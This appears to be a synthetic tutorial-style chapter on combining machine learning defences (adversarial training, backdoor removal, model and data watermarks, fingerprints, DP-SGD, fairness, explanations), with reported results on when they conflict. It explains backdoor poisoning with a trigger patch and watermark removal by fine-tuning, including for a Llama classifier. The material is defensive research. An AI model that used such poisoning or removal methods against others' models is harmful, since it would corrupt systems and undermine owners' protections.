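# Combining several machine learning defences without losing accuracy or protection

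## The attacks, the defences and what each defence costs in accuracy

A machine learning defence protects a model, its owner or the people the model affects from one kind of harm. Some defences make a model harder to fool with altered inputs. Others limit the damage from tampered training data, help an owner prove that a model was stolen, hide who was in the training data, or make a model's errors more even across groups of people. Most defences address a single risk, but a deployed model may face several at once, as Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025) observe in *AMULET*, which describes a software library for testing defences.

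A classifier that reads chest X-rays for a chain of hospitals could face several problems. Someone filing a false insurance claim could alter an image slightly so that the model reports a disease. A supplier of training images could include doctored ones. A competitor could copy the model by sending it images and recording the answers. An outsider could work out that a certain patient's scan was in the training set. The model could also miss disease more often in women than in men. Each problem has a published defence with evidence that it works, but that evidence nearly always comes from a model with no other defence. It therefore doesn't show whether the defences still work together, since one can undo another, or how much ordinary accuracy remains once all of them are in place.

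In *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts*, Duddu, Zhang and Asokan (2024) sorted the common defences into eight kinds and measured examples of each on the same two image datasets, first alone and then in combination. Their list omits some defences, including those specific to language models, but it covers the risks in the hospital example.

### Training, clean accuracy and the three pipeline stages

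A classifier is a function $f_\theta$ that takes an input $x$ and returns a label. The symbol $\theta$ stands for its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Training needs a dataset $D_{tr}$ of inputs with their correct labels $y$, and a loss $\ell(f_\theta(x), y)$, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. The aim is to find parameters that keep the average loss small:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{|D_{tr}|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_{tr}} \ell(f_\theta(x),y) \; + \; \lambda R(\theta)$$

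The regulariser $R(\theta)$ penalises very large parameters, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The usual way to minimise the whole expression is gradient descent, which computes the direction in which the expression rises fastest (the gradient), moves the parameters a small step the other way, and repeats this many times.

Clean accuracy, which papers also call utility, is the share of ordinary test inputs that the trained model labels correctly. With $D_{te}$ for the test data, $\hat f(x)$ for the model's most likely label and $\mathbb{I}$ for a function that equals 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise,

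$$\phi_u = \frac{1}{|D_{te}|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_{te}} \mathbb{I}\{\hat f(x)=y\}$$

In this section, "accuracy" means the accuracy of a model. It is separate from the accuracy of a method for predicting which defences work together, such as the rule set Def\Con.

Engineers can apply a defence at three stages of the pipeline. Before training, they can change the data, for instance by deleting suspicious records. During training, they can change the loss or how the parameters are updated. After training, they can edit the finished model, or leave it unchanged and process its inputs and outputs. The same risk may have defences at every stage. For example, an engineer can defend against altered inputs by adding transformed images to the training data, training on attacked images, or cleaning each image before it reaches the model.

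### Evasion and poisoning

In an evasion attack, the attacker changes an input $x$ to a trained model so that the model gets it wrong. The attacker looks for the perturbation $\delta$, no larger than a budget $\epsilon_{rob}$, that makes the loss as high as possible. The changed input $x+\delta$ is called an adversarial example. For images, the budget often limits the change to each pixel value, for example to 8/255 of the full range, which a person would hardly notice.

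The main defence is adversarial training, which puts the attack inside the training objective:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{|D_{tr}|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_{tr}} \; \max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon_{rob}} \ell(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)$$

The training program searches for the inner maximum by attacking each batch of examples, then works towards the outer minimum by adjusting the parameters to reduce the loss on the perturbed examples. The attack finds only an approximate maximum, so ordinary adversarial training doesn't prove that the model is robust. Randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to inputs, does give a certified guarantee against perturbations within a set budget.

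The metric is robust accuracy, the share of perturbed test inputs that the model still classifies correctly. A weak attack gives any defence a high score, so many researchers use AutoAttack, a standard bundle of four attacks. Duddu and colleagues ran several versions of it and kept the lowest score.

Poisoning happens earlier, when the attacker corrupts the training data. The attacker may only want to make the model worse, or may plant a backdoor by giving some training examples a trigger pattern and a false label. The model then gives the attacker's chosen answer whenever the trigger appears. In their experiments, Duddu and colleagues paste a white square of five by five pixels onto a tenth of the training images. Defenders can screen the data for outliers before training, fine-tune the model on examples known to be clean, or prune it by deleting the parameters that respond to the trigger.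 The metric is attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs to which the model gives the attacker's label, so lower is better.

### Watermarks and fingerprints

Some defences provide evidence of an attack afterwards instead of preventing it. A thief can copy a model's files or, in model extraction, use the model's answers to queries to train a surrogate that imitates it. A model watermark is a behaviour that the owner plants in the model and that is meant to survive in such copies. The owner can plant it before training, by adding backdoor examples with a private trigger, or during training, by changing the loss. The owner can also plant a watermark through the model's answers. The system DAWN deliberately returns a wrong label for a small fraction of queries (0.2% in these experiments), so a surrogate trained on the answers learns those errors too. Watermark accuracy is the share of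 watermarked inputs that get the planted label. For DAWN, it is measured on the thief's surrogate.

A data watermark protects a dataset from unauthorised use, such as training a face recogniser on scraped photographs. The dataset's owner marks some of the records and later tests whether a suspect model reacts to the marks. A data watermark can use the same backdoor as a model watermark, but it should flag a model that someone trains from scratch on the dataset, whereas a model watermark should not, because that model counts as independent work. The metric is the rate of successful detection, based on a statistical comparison of the model's outputs for 100 marked and 100 unmarked samples.

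In fingerprinting, the owner extracts identifying features from the unmodified model and looks for them in the suspect model. Duddu and colleagues tested a variant called dataset inference, in which a second classifier learns how the model's internal responses differ between its training data and other data. If the suspect model shows the same difference at a p-value below 0.05, the owner has a match.

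### Differential privacy

A model can leak its training data even if it only gives out predictions. Models tend to behave differently on records from their training set, and membership inference attacks use this difference to work out whether a given record was in the set. *SoK* (Duddu, Szyller and Asokan, 2023), a survey of how defences affect risks they were not built for, gives dating apps and health conditions as cases where membership alone is sensitive. Data reconstruction attacks recover the records themselves.

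Differential privacy counters both by limiting how much the trained model can depend on any one record. A training procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for every pair of datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in exactly one record, and for every set $S$ of possible results,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]-\delta \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]$$

A smaller value of $\varepsilon$, the privacy budget, gives stricter privacy. Leaving $\delta$ aside, one person's record can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most 2.7 when $\varepsilon=1$, and by a factor of nearly 3,000 when $\varepsilon=8$. Here $\delta$ is a small allowance for breaches of that bound, unrelated to the perturbation $\delta$ above. In *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification*, Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues (2026) advise keeping it no larger than one over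 the number of training records.

The usual method is DP-SGD, a modified gradient descent. Each step draws a random batch, computes a separate gradient $g_i$ for every example in it, and clips any gradient longer than a chosen length $C$. It then adds Gaussian noise to the sum before moving the parameters:

$$\bar g_i = g_i\cdot\min\!\left(1,\frac{C}{\|g_i\|_2}\right), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \frac{\alpha}{L}\left(\sum_i \bar g_i + \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2C^2 I)\right)$$

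Here $\alpha$ is the step size, $L$ the expected batch size and $\sigma$ the noise multiplier. Clipping ensures that no example can shift the sum by more than $C$, and noise proportional to $C$ then masks whether the example was present. A program called a privacy accountant adds up the leakage over all steps and returns the final $\varepsilon$. Clipping hinders learning by distorting the average gradient, and noise does so by adding random error to every step.

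The metric for differential privacy is $\varepsilon$, a proven upper bound on leakage, whereas robust accuracy measures only how well a model withstands known attacks. Computing anything from the finished model uses no more of the privacy budget.

### Group fairness and explanations

A model can have high accuracy overall and still treat groups differently. Group fairness methods reduce such gaps by altering the data, by adding a penalty to the loss, or by adjusting decision thresholds for each group after training. The metric that Duddu and colleagues use is the equalised odds gap. For a sensitive attribute $A$ with two values, such as sex, it is

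$$P(\hat Y=\hat y \mid A=0, Y=y) - P(\hat Y=\hat y \mid A=1, Y=y)$$

for each combination of true label $y$ and predicted label $\hat y$. A gap of zero means that people with the same true label get each prediction equally often whichever group they belong to.

Explanations count as a defence because they help people notice when a model relies on something it should not. Attribution methods, the type used in these experiments, score how much each part of an input contributed to the prediction. Other types identify influential training records, or the smallest change in the input that would have produced a better outcome for the person. The quality of an explanation is hard to measure. Attributions should add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for an all-zero baseline, and Duddu and colleagues use the error in that sum, called the convergence delta,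 as their measure. An explanation with a low convergence delta may still not be useful to a person.

### The cost of a single defence

Duddu and colleagues trained a small two-layer network on Fashion-MNIST, which contains 28-by-28-pixel pictures of clothing in ten classes. They trained a larger network, VGG16, on UTKFace to tell whether a face belongs to someone under 30. The table gives their averages over five runs. Where a cell in the last column has two numbers, the first is for Fashion-MNIST and the second is for UTKFace.

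| Defence | Stage | Clean accuracy, Fashion-MNIST (%) | Clean accuracy, UTKFace (%) | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90.97 | 80.28 | Robust accuracy 7.96 / 0.00; backdoor success 99.95 / 99.98 |
| Adversarial training | During | 86.93 | 73.38 | Robust accuracy 76.59 / 37.38 |
| Fine-tuning against backdoors | During | 89.38 | 79.02 | Backdoor success 9.94 / 56.62 |
| Pruning against backdoors | After | 86.48 | 65.42 | Backdoor success 66.44 / 8.59 |
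| Model watermark, backdoor | Before | 90.15 | 79.79 | Watermark accuracy 99.91 / 100 |
| Model watermark, changed loss | During | 80.87 | 66.71 | Watermark accuracy 85.61 / 93.74 |
| Model watermark, DAWN | After | 90.56 | 80.82 | Watermark accuracy 100 / 78.10 |
| Data watermark | Before | about 90 | 79.93 | Detection 100 / 100 |
| Fingerprint | After | no change | no change | p < 0.05 on both |
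| DP-SGD | During | 86.82 | 74.07 | ε = 1.36 / 2.89 |
| Fairness penalty | During | – | 76.85 | Equalised odds gap 10.89, from 28.10 |
| Explanations | After | no change | no change | Convergence delta 0.12 / 0.59 |

The fairness row has no entry for Fashion-MNIST because that dataset has no sensitive attribute. The data-watermark figures for Fashion-MNIST come from models that also had a fingerprint or an explanation, neither of which changes the model.

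Adversarial training and DP-SGD each lower accuracy by about four points on the clothing images in Fashion-MNIST and by six or seven points on face images. Backdoor watermarks lower it by less than a point, as expected, because they plant a pattern in only some of the records. The changed-loss watermark has the largest measured drop on Fashion-MNIST, ten points, but that figure is uncertain. When Duddu and colleagues added explanations to the same watermark, clean accuracy was 86.94%, six points higher, even though explanations don't change the model.

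A defence that barely lowers accuracy can also protect weakly. Fine-tuning reduced accuracy only slightly on UTKFace, but backdoor success averaged 56.62% with a standard deviation of nearly 38 points, so fine-tuning worked in some runs and failed in others. Pruning removed the backdoor far more reliably on the same data but lowered clean accuracy by almost 15 points. Training on augmented images, which earlier studies credit with raising clean accuracy, did not work as an evasion defence on these datasets, and Duddu and colleagues dropped it.

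The models above are small and were tested on easy pictures. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all 186 adversarially trained models on the public leaderboard RobustBench with undefended ones. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the most robust model has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy, while the best undefended model has 99.5% clean accuracy. On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes and was tested with half the perturbation budget, the most robust model has 78.80% clean accuracy and 62.12% robust accuracy, while the best undefended model has 91.0% clean accuracy. The newest entry on the leaderboard dates from 2024.

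The measured accuracy loss depends on which undefended model is used for comparison. On ImageNet, the average robust model trails the best undefended model by 17.9 points, but trails an undefended model of the same architecture by only 8.5. The second figure is closer to the loss caused by the defence itself, and the table above uses the same sort of comparison. Bunzel's average losses against matched architectures range from 3.5 points on the easiest benchmark to 17.5 on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. About half of those matches use a related architecture because no exact match had been published.

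In private training, accuracy often depends most on whether the model can learn from public data first. The best DP-SGD result that *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (2026) cites for a model trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 at $\varepsilon=1$ is 56.4%. The paper's own method reaches 82.96%, but its guarantee is weaker because it protects only the images, not their labels. Mokhtari and colleagues report 94.7% at the same $\varepsilon$ for a network pre-trained on public ImageNet images. They doubt that such figures carry over to sensitive data, and their own tests support that doubt. On EyePACS, a set of retinal scans for diagnosing diabetic eye disease, the same kind of pre-trained network scored 80.78 at $\varepsilon=8$ and 83.61 without privacy, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. The best non-private system scores 95.1.

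Language models show the same spread in lost accuracy. Google pre-trained VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model, entirely with DP-SGD at $\varepsilon\le 2$. In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) report that it scored 39.09 on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion, against 61.04 for the non-private Gemma 3 of the same size. On the trivia test TriviaQA, it scored 11.24 against 39.75. They consider it as useful as non-private models from about five years earlier, but they detected no memorised training text in its output.

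Privately fine-tuning an existing language model can reduce accuracy much less, depending on the task. Waheed and colleagues privately fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B to tell positive from negative film reviews, and accuracy fell from a baseline of 95.76% by at most 2.0 points at $\varepsilon=8$ and 7.6 at $\varepsilon=1$. A filter that deletes suspicious words to block backdoors lowered the same model's accuracy by roughly two points. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) reports a larger drop on a harder task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, with three possible answers. The accuracy of the smaller Llama-3.2-1B fell from 79.5% to 48.3% at $\varepsilon=8$.

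## What makes a combination successful, and four criteria for a method of choosing one

In a successful combination, each defence protects about as well as it does alone, and the model stays accurate on ordinary inputs. Waheed and colleagues count a failure in either respect as a conflict. Other researchers treat the two kinds of failure separately, and they also differ on how large a loss is acceptable. Whether a pair of defences counts as successful often depends on these choices.

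### The threshold test

Szyller and Asokan (2022), in *Conflicting Interactions Among Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models*, set a limit on the loss in each metric. Let $f_i$ be the model with only defence $i$, and $f_C$ the model with the whole combination. The metric for defence $i$ is $\phi_i$ (for adversarial training, robust accuracy), and $\phi_u$ is clean accuracy. If higher values are better for every metric, the combination succeeds when

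$$\phi_i(f_i)-\phi_i(f_C) < t_i \;\text{ for every } i, \qquad \min_i \phi_u(f_i)-\phi_u(f_C) < t_u$$

Each threshold $t$ is the largest drop the model's owner will accept. The defences conflict if any drop exceeds its threshold. Szyller and Asokan's formula doesn't specify which single-defence model is the baseline for clean accuracy. The version here uses the least accurate one, as Duddu and colleagues do.

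Szyller and Asokan allowed clean accuracy to drop by up to 10 percentage points, robust accuracy by 10 and watermark accuracy by 30. The looser limit for watermarks is reasonable because a weakened watermark can still be strong evidence. A model guessing among ten classes would match at least 70 of 100 planted labels with a probability of about $10^{-46}$. For fingerprints, they required a p-value of at most 0.001, regardless of the fingerprint's p-value when used alone. They fixed the privacy budget of DP-SGD before training, so a conflict involving DP-SGD can only appear in the other metrics. They stress that acceptable limits depend on the application.

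Accuracy also varies between training runs, so they trained each single-defence model five times and each pair ten times. They first used a t-test to check for a difference from the baseline. If they found one, they ran an equivalence test, which assumes that the difference exceeds the limit unless there is enough evidence that it doesn't.

### A worked case on Fashion-MNIST

One pair combines adversarial training with a backdoor watermark on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images. The watermark is a set of 100 pictures of handwritten digits, which the model learns to classify with labels the owner chose. With either defence alone, the model has a clean accuracy of 0.87.

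| Metric | One defence | Both defences | Drop (points) | Limit (points) | Within limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 0.87 | 0.80 | 7 | 10 | Yes |
| Robust accuracy | 0.69 | 0.51 | 18 | 10 | No |
| Watermark accuracy | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 | 30 | Yes |

The watermark survives, but the model loses too much of its resistance to altered inputs, so the pair is in conflict. The same pair would have passed if the limit on lost robust accuracy had been 20 points.

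Clean accuracy varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.06, so the average drop is uncertain. The equivalence test could not confirm that the drop was under 10 points (p = 0.15). It could confirm that the drop was under 11 points (p = 0.005), and Szyller and Asokan did not count the drop as a conflict. Changing the limit after seeing the data weakens the test, but this pair fails on robust accuracy anyway.

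An owner can also make the pair pass by choosing a weaker defence. When Szyller and Asokan reduced the perturbation budget from 0.25 to 0.1, the conflict on Fashion-MNIST disappeared. But they also measured robust accuracy against the smaller perturbations, and the model had no meaningful protection against larger ones.

### What the baseline hides

The test compares the combination with models that already have a defence, so the measured drop in accuracy on Fashion-MNIST is only 7 points. The model with both defences is 11 points less accurate than an undefended model, which scores 0.91.

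The difference can be much larger. On CIFAR-10, Szyller and Asokan's undefended model has a clean accuracy of 0.92, and DP-SGD alone reduces this to 0.38. Adding a data watermark reduces it further to 0.35, so the model gets about two thirds of the pictures wrong. Szyller and Asokan report no conflict because the watermark remains detectable and accuracy is only three percentage points lower than with DP-SGD alone.

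Their framework includes a separate test that compares a single defence with the undefended model. To pass, the defence has to improve protection by more than a set threshold and reduce clean accuracy by less than a second threshold. DP-SGD, which loses 54 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10, would fail any strict version of that test. An owner therefore needs to compare each defence with the undefended model before comparing the combination with the single defences.

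### Whether a combination can be more accurate than its parts

Szyller and Asokan assume that a combined model can't have higher clean accuracy than the least accurate of its single-defence models:

$$\phi_u(f_C) \le \min_i \phi_u(f_i)$$

One result from Duddu and colleagues appears to be an exception. On Fashion-MNIST, adversarial training gave a clean accuracy of 86.93% alone and 90.38% with DAWN, the answer-based watermark. DAWN changes too few answers to explain a gain of more than three points, so the higher figure may come from a different model. Duddu and colleagues don't state whether they measured clean accuracy on the protected model or on the thief's surrogate, which they used for watermark accuracy. When they added explanations, which leave the model unchanged, to the same two defences, clean accuracy was 87.38%. This is close to the figure for adversarial training alone, which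 also makes a real gain doubtful.

Adversarial training followed by pruning is a clearer exception, since it involves no surrogate. On Fashion-MNIST, the pair had a clean accuracy of 90.39%, against 86.93% and 86.48% for the two defences alone, but robust accuracy fell from 76.59% to 46.00%. On the face images of UTKFace, clean accuracy rose to 80.28%, the same as the undefended average, and robust accuracy fell to zero. Pruning seems to have removed the effect of adversarial training, including the loss of clean accuracy it causes. The assumption is therefore false for some combinations, and an unexpected rise in clean accuracy can be a sign that one defence has undone another.

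### Effective combinations, viable combinations and the Pareto frontier

Duddu and colleagues assess protection and clean accuracy separately. They call a combination effective if none of its defences protects much less than it does alone. A combination is viable if it is effective and its clean accuracy is close to that of the least accurate single-defence model. By these definitions, Szyller and Asokan test for viability. Duddu and colleagues report that every effective combination in their experiments was also viable. Viability is relative to models that already have a defence, so even the CIFAR-10 model with a clean accuracy of 0.35 would count as viable.

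Duddu and colleagues count a combination as a conflict if even one metric is worse than the baseline on either of their two datasets. This rule is strict, but it leaves room for leniency because it sets no numerical limit for "worse". In one case they accepted a watermark accuracy of 70.19% as similar to a baseline of 78.10%, whose standard deviation was more than nine points.

Researchers can compare combinations using the Pareto frontier, since a pass or a fail doesn't show which of two is better. One result dominates another if it is at least as good on every metric and better on at least one. The frontier contains the results that no other result dominates. From any point on it, improving one metric means worsening another.

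The worked case on Fashion-MNIST is not on the frontier. Szyller and Asokan trained a second version that applied adversarial training to the clothing images but not to the watermark images. This raised clean accuracy from 0.80 to 0.84 and left watermark accuracy at 0.99 and robust accuracy at 0.51. On CIFAR-10, the same change raised clean accuracy from 0.78 to 0.80 and robust accuracy from 0.65 to 0.69, but lowered watermark accuracy from 0.97 to 0.90. Neither CIFAR-10 version dominates, so the choice depends on what the owner values more. All four models fail the threshold test on robust accuracy, so a result can be the best available and still be a conflict. A measured frontier also covers only the settings that somebody has tried.

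### The four criteria

The only sure way to find out whether defences work together is to train models with them and measure the results. This soon requires a lot of training. Szyller and Asokan trained more than 1,000 models to study six pairs on three datasets. The eleven defences that Duddu and colleagues tested form 55 pairs and 165 sets of three.

Duddu and colleagues want practitioners to choose a combination without that training. They propose four criteria for a method of choosing and use them to score the two existing approaches. One approach, optimisation, builds the defences into the training objective as penalties, constraints or players in a game. The other, separation by pipeline stage, assumes that defences work together if and only if they act at different stages.

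| Criterion | Meaning | Optimisation | Separation by stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Correctly identifies whether a combination is effective | Partly | Partly |
| Scalable | Can combine more than two defences at once | No | Yes |
| Non-invasive | Uses existing defences without changing them | No | Yes |
| General | Works for many types of defence | No | Yes |

"Accurate" here describes the method of choosing, not the model. Duddu and colleagues score the method by its balanced accuracy, which is the percentage of working combinations it correctly identifies, averaged with the same percentage for conflicting combinations. A method that approved every combination would score 50%.

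Optimisation gets only half credit for accuracy because changing the objective often creates a trade-off between the defences and clean accuracy. Duddu and colleagues think this trade-off also explains why researchers have struggled to combine more than two defences. Optimisation is not general because each new objective suits only particular defences, and sometimes only simple models such as logistic regression. Fingerprints and explanations are usually not used in training, so an engineer would have to replace them with non-standard versions.

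Separation by stage needs no changes to the defences, and it can combine three, one at each stage. But it wrongly approves a backdoor watermark followed by adversarial training, the pair in the worked case. It also rejects a data watermark combined with a backdoor model watermark because both act before training, although both worked at nearly full strength when Duddu and colleagues tested them together. *Unintended Interactions in Protecting ML Models*, a poster on the same research, lists the approach as "not accurate", with no half credit. Duddu and colleagues designed their rule set, Def\Con, to correct those errors while keeping the other three advantages.

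### Are the criteria fair to methods that build a combination?

The criteria suit methods that predict whether defences will work together. An optimisation method instead produces a new model, which the owner can measure directly. Because it makes no prediction, its half credit for accuracy is a judgement on the quality of the models it produces. Optimisation cannot meet the non-invasive criterion because it changes how the model trains.

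A practitioner who lacks the expertise to modify a defence has good reason to prefer a non-invasive method. But if two published defences conflict, a correct prediction only helps the owner avoid combining them, and modifying one may be the only way to have both. On Fashion-MNIST, DP-SGD reduced the accuracy of a backdoor watermark from 0.99 to 0.30. Szyller and Asokan restored it to 0.99 by training on the watermark images with ordinary gradient descent and on the rest with DP-SGD. They acknowledge that this puts the model's formal privacy guarantee in question, though an owner might accept that if the watermark images contain nothing private.

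Non-invasive methods can also involve adjustment. Duddu and colleagues allow changes to a defence's settings, such as the share of watermarked images, and one such change resolved a conflict between defences. But they had to train models to find the right settings, and a prediction should avoid that training.

A fairer score for an optimisation method would compare the clean accuracy and protection of its models with those of the best unmodified combination, and would also include the compute needed to train its models.

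### What the criteria leave out

None of the four criteria covers clean accuracy, so a method could meet all of them and still select a combination that makes the model useless. Duddu and colleagues suggest adding viability as a requirement, but they leave predicting it to future work. When two defences each lower clean accuracy, combining them may lower it further, or no further than the one that lowers it more does alone. Duddu and colleagues could not identify what determines which happens.

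The size of a loss is missing too. Adding a data watermark to DAWN lowered its watermark accuracy on face images from 78.10% to 62.26% but did no harm on clothing images. Pruning after adversarial training eliminated robust accuracy on faces. Duddu and colleagues initially counted both as conflicts. They left out the size of each loss because defences have no common unit of loss, and a five-point loss in one defence may matter more than a ten-point loss in another. That is a good reason not to add the losses together, but a method could still report each one separately.

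The criteria also don't require a method to find the best order for the defences. *Defenses at Odds* (2026) tested 144 ordered combinations in large language models and found that the effects varied with the order and the model. *Landseer* (Sharma, Torres-Arias and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system for running many combinations automatically, found that order can matter in image classifiers too. The order of outlier removal and watermarking made a difference, but only when the model also had another defence.

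Sharma and colleagues address another omission by distinguishing two kinds of composability. Defences are structurally composable if their software can run in one pipeline, with each program producing output the next can use. They are qualitatively composable if they can then work together without significantly reducing each other's protection or the whole system's performance.

Qualitative composability is similar to viability, but Sharma and colleagues set tighter limits than Szyller and Asokan do. They treat a change of less than 2% in a metric as negligible and one of more than 5% as severe. By that standard, the drop in clean accuracy from 0.87 to 0.80 in the worked case is severe. They also measure the effect of a defence against a different baseline, which is the same combination without that defence. In a large combination, several defences could therefore each cause a negligible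 loss while the total loss was serious.

Structural composability comes first, because defences must run together before anyone can measure how they interact. The non-invasive criterion assumes that they can. Sharma and colleagues examined 35 published defences and found no public code for 11. They set aside four more that worked only on tabular data and six with bugs they could not repair, which left 14. Some of those needed small changes, such as updates for newer software. One outlier-detection program produced only a list of zeros and ones, so the researchers had to add a step that deleted the flagged records before training.

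## Why one defence weakens another

Knowing why two defences conflict helps to show whether the conflict can be repaired. Duddu and colleagues name two causes. One defence may depend on a weakness that the other removes, or a later defence may overwrite changes that an earlier one made to the model. Defences can also interfere less directly by changing the same property of the model, such as how much it memorises or how far its training examples lie from the decision boundary, where the predicted label changes. Some pairs of defences interfere in more than one of these ways.

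### Six pairs of defences

Much of the evidence comes from Szyller and Asokan, who tested six pairs of defences. Each pair combined a training method (DP-SGD or adversarial training) with a way of proving ownership (a backdoor watermark of 100 images, a fingerprint called dataset inference, or a data watermark called radioactive data).

To make radioactive data, a dataset's owner slightly changes a tenth of the training images, computing the changes much like adversarial examples. The owner then tests a suspect model by comparing its loss on the original and marked versions of those images. A model trained on the marked versions has a lower loss on them, so a higher loss on the originals is evidence that someone trained the model on the dataset. Szyller and Asokan required a difference of at least 0.01.

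The table shows how the average of each measure changed from one defence to two on MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. The privacy budget for DP-SGD was $\varepsilon=3$.

| Pair | Measure | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Conflict? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD, backdoor watermark | Watermark accuracy | 0.97 → 0.36 | 0.99 → 0.30 | 0.97 → 0.12 | Yes |
| DP-SGD, radioactive data | Loss difference | 0.284 → 0.091 | 0.191 → 0.11 | 0.202 → 0.19 | No |
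| DP-SGD, dataset inference | p-value | about 10⁻³⁰ or less | about 10⁻³⁰ or less | about 10⁻³⁰ or less | No |
| Adversarial training, backdoor watermark | Robust accuracy | 0.95 → 0.88 | 0.69 → 0.51 | 0.82 → 0.65 | Yes, on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 |
| Adversarial training, radioactive data | Loss difference | 0.284 → 0.001 | 0.191 → 0.000 | 0.202 → 0.003 | Yes |
| Adversarial training, dataset inference | p-value | about 10⁻³⁰ or less | about 10⁻³⁰ or less | about 10⁻³⁰ or less | No |

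Adversarial training left the backdoor watermark's accuracy at 0.97 or higher, so the table gives robust accuracy for that pair. Szyller and Asokan found no conflict over clean accuracy in any pair.

### Depending on a weakness

A backdoor watermark only works in a model that is open to poisoning. The watermark images look nothing like the other training images and have arbitrary labels, so the model can learn them only by memorising them, which takes large gradients. DP-SGD clips those gradients and adds noise, so 100 watermark images among 50,000 or more training images have little effect on the parameters.

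How much evidence of ownership remains depends on the dataset. On CIFAR-10, the model matched 12 of the 100 planted labels, and random guessing among ten classes would match at least that many about 30% of the time. On MNIST, it matched 36, and the probability of guessing at least that many is about three in a trillion. The MNIST watermark still counts as a conflict because it lost more than the 30 points that Szyller and Asokan allow. An owner with a looser limit might still use it, though the watermark would have less margin if a thief tried to remove it.

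Radioactive data depends on another weakness, a model's sensitivity to tiny changes in its input. Adversarial training replaces every training image, marked or not, with a perturbed version. The model learns to ignore small perturbations, so its loss hardly differs between the original and marked images. DP-SGD did less damage because the marks appear in many images and push the model in a few shared directions, so their effects add up even though clipping limits each one.

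Some fingerprints have the same problem as radioactive data. One type consists of adversarial examples that fool a model and its copies but not independently trained models. Duddu and colleagues cite Lukas and colleagues (2021), who found that this type fails if either the owner's model or the thief's copy has had adversarial training.

Dataset inference still worked with both training methods. Szyller and Asokan had suspected that it might not, because both methods can move the decision boundary that the fingerprint is taken from. They report its p-values only as upper limits, which could hide a partial loss. Dataset inference can also give false positives. When they split CIFAR-10 into two halves and trained a model on each, it identified the second model as stolen from the first with a p-value of $10^{-12}$, although the two models shared no training images. An owner who chooses dataset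 inference because it avoids conflicts could therefore accuse an innocent competitor.

### Overwriting earlier changes

Defences that change a neural network adjust the same parameters, so a later adjustment can undo an earlier one. For example, pruning after adversarial training eliminated robust accuracy on face images.

Fine-tuning, another defence against backdoors, can overwrite an owner's watermark. In a test reported in *Towards Robust Model Watermark via Reducing Parametric Vulnerability* (2023), fine-tuning reduced the accuracy of an ordinary watermark from 99.56% to 56.78%. The test used fine-tuning to simulate a thief trying to remove the watermark, but a defender who fine-tunes a model to remove a backdoor changes the parameters in a similar way.

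Adversarial training weakened the watermark against four of six removal methods and strengthened it against two. In a model trained this way, fine-tuning reduced watermark accuracy from 98.66% to 20.59%. A likely reason for the weakening is that adversarial training stabilises predictions when the input changes, whereas removal methods change the model's parameters. The high watermark accuracy that Szyller and Asokan measured after adversarial training may therefore overstate how well the watermark would survive attempts to remove it from a stolen model.

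### Overfitting and memorisation

In *SoK*, their earlier survey, Duddu and colleagues propose that overfitting and memorisation underlie the side effects of defences. A model overfits when it is more accurate on its training data than on new data. Memorisation concerns a single record. For a record $i$ with input $x_i$ and label $y_i$, a training set $S$ and a training procedure $\mathcal{A}$, it is

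$$\text{mem}(\mathcal{A},S,i)=\Pr_{f\leftarrow\mathcal{A}(S)}[f(x_i)=y_i]-\Pr_{f\leftarrow\mathcal{A}(S\setminus i)}[f(x_i)=y_i]$$

A value near 1 means the model gets the record right only if the record was in its training set. A successful backdoor watermark should have a high value, since the planted labels are arbitrary.

Duddu and colleagues list factors that influence overfitting, memorisation or both, including the size of the training set, the number of rare examples, the model's capacity and the distance of training examples from the decision boundary. They use published research to record how each defence and each risk varies with these factors. If a defence shifts a factor in the direction that makes an attack easier, they predict a higher risk. For example, evasion is easier when the boundary is close to the training examples, and group fairness tends to bring it closer, so a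 fair model should be easier to fool.

Factors can predict opposite effects. The tables for adversarial training and membership inference share six factors, four of which predict less leakage and two of which predict more. Published attacks have shown that leakage increases. The framework predicts this correctly only if an expert prioritises one factor, the difference between the model's behaviour on training data and on other data. Duddu and colleagues say that such choices need expert knowledge.

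They compared their predictions mainly with the research they had drawn the framework from, which is a weak test. They also tested two new predictions. The first was that fairness would make it harder for an attacker to reconstruct a model's inputs. On census records with ten attributes, fairness raised the reconstruction error from 0.85 to 0.95 and lowered clean accuracy from 84.40% to 77.96%. With 20 or 30 attributes, fairness hardly changed the error, as they had expected.

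They also predicted that explanations would reveal the make-up of the training data. When the model used 15 attributes, an attacker who saw only explanations could tell a training set with 10% women from one with 50% in 81.07% of cases. With 35 attributes and the same explanation method, the attacker succeeded in 50.43% of cases, about the same as guessing.

Both predictions held, but Duddu and colleagues chose these cases partly because they already had the code. The framework shows correlations and doesn't establish causes. Aalto University's *Deployment Concerns for ML Systems* (2026), an overview of this research, still describes the role of overfitting and memorisation as a conjecture. The framework predicts how a defence affects a risk, which is only indirect evidence of how it affects a second defence. A fairness defence may make evasion easier, for instance, but adversarial training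 might still compensate.

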